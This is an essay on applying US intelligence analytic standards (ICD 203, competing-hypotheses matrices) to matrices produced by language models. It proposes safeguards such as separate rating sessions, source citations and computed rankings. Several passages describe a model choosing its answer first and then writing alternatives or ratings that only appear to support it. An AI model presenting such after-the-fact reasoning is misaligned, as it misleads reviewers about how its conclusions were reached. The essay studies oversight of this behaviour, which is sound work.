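### What Directive 203 requires

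In the United States, those standards come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines analysis of alternatives as "the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses". A report should identify and assess plausible alternatives, discuss factors such as their assumptions, likelihood or implications for US interests, and name indicators that would make each one more or less likely. Assessing alternatives is particularly important when a major judgement is very uncertain, or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences.

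The directive also requires analysts to use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias" and to consider contrary information, but it doesn't prescribe ACH or any other technique. Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) agreed that it details the characteristics analysis should have, not how to conduct it. The regular reviews that the directive requires of every agency also assess finished products.

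A model can therefore meet the requirement on paper after it has settled on an answer. In the leaked-files case, it could choose the employee and then add this paragraph (an invented example):

> Another employee may have copied the files. We judge this unlikely, assuming nobody else had a motive. A login from an unknown device would make it more likely.

The paragraph includes a plausible alternative, its likelihood, an assumption and an indicator, but a model could write all of it without comparing the other employees with any of the evidence.

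Reviewers apply the directive with a 26-page rating scale, which van Gelder describes in *The ODNI Rating Scale* (2019). Two raters agree on a score for each standard, from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), and a third checks their work. Van Gelder's research group, the SWARM Project, had people use the scale, and their feedback suggested that it encouraged box-ticking. A tired rater might reward a report for separating facts from assumptions without checking whether it did so correctly, and could easily do the same with a section on alternatives.

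Checking the alternatives properly is hard work. As van Gelder points out, raters have to think through the assumptions and likelihoods for themselves, which can take as much effort as writing the report. The scale also gives no points for accuracy. If a manager simply added up the other eight ratings, a report could score 24 out of 24 and still be wrong. (Van Gelder doesn't know whether ODNI calculates totals.)

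The scale has some value. SWARM found poor agreement between single raters but reasonable agreement when it combined three people's independent ratings. In another study, ratings made with the scale broadly matched the group's own expert assessments. But raters can agree completely about a text without knowing whether the alternatives it presents influenced its conclusion.

Van Gelder suggests that it may be quicker to start with full marks and deduct points for specific faults. That would suit a matrix made by a language model, as long as the procedure lets a reviewer find the matrix's faults.

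### Seven safeguards

The failures in earlier experiments suggest the following sequence.

1. **Record the model's first answer.** A separate session receives the question and the evidence, and the program saves its conclusion for comparison with the matrix. The later sessions must not receive this first answer, because it could anchor them.
2. **Fix the hypotheses before showing the evidence.** This stops the model from picking weak rivals once it knows which ones would threaten its favourite. But evidence sometimes suggests a hypothesis that nobody had thought of, so the program should allow additions. Each one needs a date, a reason and ratings for all the evidence, including the items that the model had already rated.
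3. **Rate the evidence in separate sessions, without naming a favourite.** A model that doesn't know which hypothesis is ahead can't adjust its ratings to protect it. One session per cell is the strictest version, but diagnosticity is a comparison, and a model that sees only one hypothesis can't compare. One session per row, with the hypotheses in random order, is probably a better compromise.
4. **Cite a source passage for every rating.** This exposes invented evidence and makes it easier to notice that several rows repeat one report. A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant, though, and no citation will lead the reviewer to a report that the model left out.
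5. **Compute the ranking in ordinary code.** The conclusion then follows from the ratings, but only the third step guards against ratings chosen to suit a favourite.
6. **Recalculate the ranking without each item.** This identifies the evidence on which the conclusion depends.
7. **Keep the discarded hypotheses**, along with the evidence against each, so that candidate compression can't hide them.

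The fourth step extends an existing rule in the companion Directive 206, which requires a citation whenever an alternative hypothesis depends on a source, according to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*. The citation should lead to the most original source available, so if three colleagues repeat one person's story, the citations for all three should lead to that person.

The safeguards differ in how much evidence supports them and how much work they add. The last column shows the added work, calculated rather than timed, for a matrix with 12 items and 5 hypotheses.

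| Safeguard | Main support | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Cox and colleagues' comparison of accuracy with and without written working | 1 session, or about 10 to see how much the answer varies |
| Hypotheses fixed first | A proposal, with indirect support from the mining-truck failure where an agent without the reporter's theory found the fault | 1 session, and a person's time to approve the list |
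| Separate ratings | A proposal based on how earlier text influences a model | 12 sessions by row, or 60 by cell |
| Source passages | Existing sourcing rules and a working system, GroundWork | Up to 60 passages for a person to read |
| Ranking in code | Somov and colleagues' experiment with checklists and rubrics | Almost none |
| Recalculation | Experiments that removed evidence from medical cases | 12 calculations, which take a computer almost no time |
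| Discarded hypotheses | A proposal based on the logs in which Zhong and colleagues saw compression | Almost none to store, and a few minutes to read |

The 60 sessions can run in parallel, so they needn't take 60 times as long as one. The reviewer's time is the bigger constraint, since checking every cell would take an hour at one minute per passage.

Random spot checks save time but are bad at finding a single important error. Suppose 6 of the 60 ratings are wrong and the reviewer checks 10 at random. The probability of finding at least one error is

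1 - C(54, 10) / C(60, 10) = 68%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If only one rating is wrong, the probability falls to 10/60, or 17%, and that one rating might decide the ranking.

A reviewer can recalculate the results to find out where to look first. The results below are for the leaked-files case and count the three colleagues' accounts as one report. The last column uses ODNI's prescribed terms for probability ranges.

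| Evidence included | Probability that the employee did it | Prescribed term |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's report and building records | 21% | Unlikely |
| Building records only | 14% | Very unlikely |
| Colleague's report only | 62% | Likely |

The reviewer should open the building records first, because without them the judgement changes from "unlikely" to "likely".

Removing one row at a time fails if several rows repeat the same source. If three documents repeat the same building records and the program treats them as independent, removing one leaves the employee's probability at only about 4%. No single row then seems to matter, although all three depend on one fact. The program should also remove all rows from the same original source together.

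The program needs to save every run and every prompt, because even a complete record of one run can mislead if someone repeated the exercise ten times and filed the version they liked. Before anyone adopts the tool, its developers can also measure its dependence rate and run the crossed experiment on anchoring, which a reviewer with one report and a deadline can't do. Roberts's tool also ends with human review, but a finished spreadsheet gives the reviewer much less information than these records would.

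### GroundWork: evidence that doesn't separate the judgements

*GroundWork* combines several of these ideas. A model divides documents into short segments and extracts their claims, evidence and objections. It also extracts warrants, the often unstated rules that make a piece of evidence relevant to a claim. A separate check compares each piece of evidence with the surrounding source text and stores the passage.

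The analyst writes two or more rival judgements and starts a comparison. The system retrieves items that bear on any of them and labels whether each item supports, attacks or is neutral towards each judgement. It leaves out neutral items and arranges the rest in a matrix based on ACH, with the most diagnostic rows at the top. The analyst can override a label or set an item aside. The model can propose additions to the argument, but they enter it only when the analyst accepts them.

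In the intelligence example, an analyst considers two judgements, that the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth permanent magnets within five years and that it can't. The evidence comes from five public assessments, including reports by the US Geological Survey and RAND.

Much of the evidence describes limited American production and dependence on China. This evidence fits both judgements, not just "can't", because the United States depends on China today whether or not it closes the gap in five years. Reports of opportunities in refining and manufacturing are weaker support for "can" than they sound, because they don't show that anyone could build the plants in time.

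The analyst concludes that the documents show the country's vulnerability but don't settle the five-year question, and lists milestones to watch, chiefly whether processing and magnet production in the US and allied countries grow fast enough. This is more useful than a forced choice. But the analyst got there by reading the matrix alongside the sources, and a reviewer who looked only at the labels could have mistaken the shared problem for evidence favoring one side.

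A simple count of the evidence can mislead. In a medical example, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment, and the system finds 16 items for the claim and 4 against. Colouring the items by document shows that 12 of the 16 come from four studies in mice. In the clinical trial, tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who received the combination and 36.0% of those who received the existing treatment alone. No document states that success in mice should carry over to patients, so the system marks that warrant as inferred, which gives a reviewer a specific step to question.

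The developers wrote these scenarios to demonstrate the system, so they don't show how often ordinary users would notice the same things.

#### What four professionals thought of it

The developers also showed GroundWork to four people from their professional networks, who worked in consulting, product development, law and immunology. None worked in intelligence. Each session lasted about an hour and included a guided demonstration. The developers didn't compare GroundWork with another tool or measure trust or error detection, so the study can't show whether the matrix makes reviewers better at finding mistakes.

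The participants raised problems that any model-made matrix would have. The lawyer explained that a Supreme Court decision can outweigh a larger number of lower-court decisions. A "supports" label doesn't record that difference, so the reviewer also needs the source's authority and date.

The business executive spot-checked AI summaries, "especially if it's an area that I do have a lot of familiarity with". This is a reasonable way to catch obvious errors, but unfamiliar subjects get the least checking, and those are where a reader is most likely to need the model's help.

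The consultant said that organising documents was also a way to understand them. A reviewer who starts with a finished matrix skips that work and may know too little about the material to notice a missing hypothesis.

### Does a matrix make reviewers trust the right reports?

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, National Intelligence University researcher Pfaff (2026) warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. She also warns that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses. A matrix could help a reader reject such hypotheses, or it could make them look better supported than they are.

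Researchers could distinguish these effects by planting errors in some reports and counting how many correct and incorrect reports reviewers accept. Asking reviewers how much they trust a report won't distinguish them, because more trust is only good if the report is right. Here are some invented results for the test with planted errors.

| What reviewers receive | Correct reports accepted | Incorrect reports accepted | Difference |
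|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Conclusion and matrix | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The matrix raises trust in both kinds of report but makes reviewers worse at telling them apart, so it would look like a success in a survey that measured only trust.

The errors should include omissions as well as bad ratings, since reviewers who can find a wrong cell may still overlook a missing row.

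### A threshold for committing to an explanation

In the magnet example, a person decided that the evidence didn't justify a conclusion. Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, proposes making that decision with an explicit rule. Each explanation receives a score between 0 and 1. The system may commit to one only if

1. its score is at least τ, the commitment threshold, and
2. it leads every plausible, incompatible rival by at least δ(τ), the separation margin.

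The people responsible for the decision set τ according to how much harm a mistake would do. The required margin grows with τ, so a more dangerous decision requires a clearer winner. Standard ACH has no required margin, so the hypothesis with the lowest inconsistency score leads even if its lead is tiny.

Pareschi applies the rule to a constructed case of computer intrusion. Attackers enter through a compromised software update, wait for about 90 days, steal login credentials and copy data out during routine backups. With a threshold of 0.75 and a margin of 0.10, the scores are:

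| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated criminals | 0.832 |
| A state gathering intelligence | 0.812 |
| A state imitating criminals | 0.799 |

All three pass the threshold, but the leader is only 0.020 ahead. The system therefore holds off on choosing one and lists evidence that would help, such as whether the attackers try to make money from their access or simply maintain it.

Decision-makers can still act while suspending commitment. In Pareschi's other example, three explanations for a disease outbreak all involve transmission at work and at home. They differ in whether commuting, poor ventilation or uneven compliance with precautions made the outbreak worse. The leading explanation is ahead by 0.051, less than the required 0.093. The authorities can still improve workplace ventilation and sick leave, which makes sense under all three explanations, and wait for more evidence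 before changing transport.

The scores are much less convincing than the rule. They start from how similar the wording of a possible cause is to that of each observation. In the outbreak example, "school transmission" gets its highest match, 0.79, from the observation that transmission through schools was weak. The two are about the same subject, but the observation is evidence against the cause. This error doesn't affect the result because none of the three explanations includes school transmission, but the same method produced the scores for those explanations.

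The formula may also have created part of the near tie in the intrusion case. A simple average gives the criminal-profit factor 0.36, the lowest of the eight. Adjusting for how the observations relate to one another raises it to 0.93 and puts all eight between 0.82 and 0.99. Explanations built from factors that all score this high will have similar scores.

Human judgement also matters more than a reader might infer from the precise numbers. In the outbreak example, the software rates all three explanations as compatible with one another, so under the rule no rival could block any of them and all three would qualify for commitment. Commitment is suspended only because people replace those ratings with negative ones, on the ground that the explanations call for different interventions. That correction is sensible. A reviewer would need to know which values the system calculated and which people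 supplied, and Pareschi lists them.

Pareschi also acknowledges that the system scores only the explanations it receives. A suspended decision doesn't mean the true explanation is among them. An opponent who knows the rule could plant ambiguous evidence to keep a defender waiting.

An ACH tool could adopt the threshold and margin without this scoring method. In the leaked-files case, changing one doubtful rating shifted the gap between the two hypotheses by about 34 points and reversed their order. To protect the conclusion against that change, the margin would have to be at least 34 points, and the original lead was well short of that. A margin set this way would depend on the uncertainty in the ratings as well as the consequences of a mistake.

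### What practitioners want to change

Some intelligence practitioners already worry that structured techniques are becoming a formality. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". It also argues that AI makes analysis of competing hypotheses more important and easier, because software can now test alternatives at scale.

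Language models could make the formality worse, since they can write fifty alternatives as easily as three. The article's other proposal is more useful to a reviewer. Under it, the standards would cover the data given to an AI system, a record of the prompts and the reasons for choosing the model. In Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment, a saved prompt would have shown at once that the user wanted a particular result.

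A second article in The Cipher Brief, by practitioners who build intelligence programmes, goes further and proposes making the recorded reasoning the main product, with the finished report as only one view of it. They observe that the alternatives an analyst considered "do not travel with the document". They would record judgements about sources, credibility and weight as structured data and keep each judgement as the analyst first made it. Once the outcome is known, they could calculate a Brier score and trace a mistake to a particular weight or relationship.

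The practitioners caution that recording judgements doesn't by itself make them more accurate. Reviewers can trace a mistake through the recorded weights only if those weights produced the conclusion. If a model reached its conclusion without using its table, an investigator could spend a long time correcting a rating that had no effect. Some intelligence questions never get a clear answer, so judgements about them can't be scored.

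The same article recommends that analysts update their assessments continuously. This could help decision-makers, but a reviewer needs a fixed copy of what the analyst and the model had at the time of each judgement. Otherwise a later correction could make an earlier judgement look better supported than it was.

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe what they can't observe themselves and to make sense of it. On that view, an analyst who has a model fill in a matrix delegates part of the work again, and the decision-maker is then two steps away from the evidence.

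The other article, *Software-Defined Intelligence*, puts more emphasis on change. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, proposes new investments and policies and warns that US intelligence could become obsolete without them. He sees growing pressure to meet customers' demands with new technology. Under such pressure, agencies are more likely to drop safeguards that take reviewers' time than ones that run automatically.

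ODNI requires agencies to deliver analysis in time for customers to act on it, and lets them adapt the standards to the production timeline. In an hour, a reviewer could compare the model's first answer with the computed ranking, remove each source in turn, and read the passages that change the result. That would leave some time to look for missing hypotheses, which the calculations can't identify.

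The CIA may soon face these choices in everyday work. Keenan reports in a blog post, *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis*, that the agency's leaders have announced AI assistants that will help draft judgements and test conclusions for human review. If the same session drafts a judgement and then tests it, the model will already have the draft in its input when the test begins, and the reviewer should at least know that.
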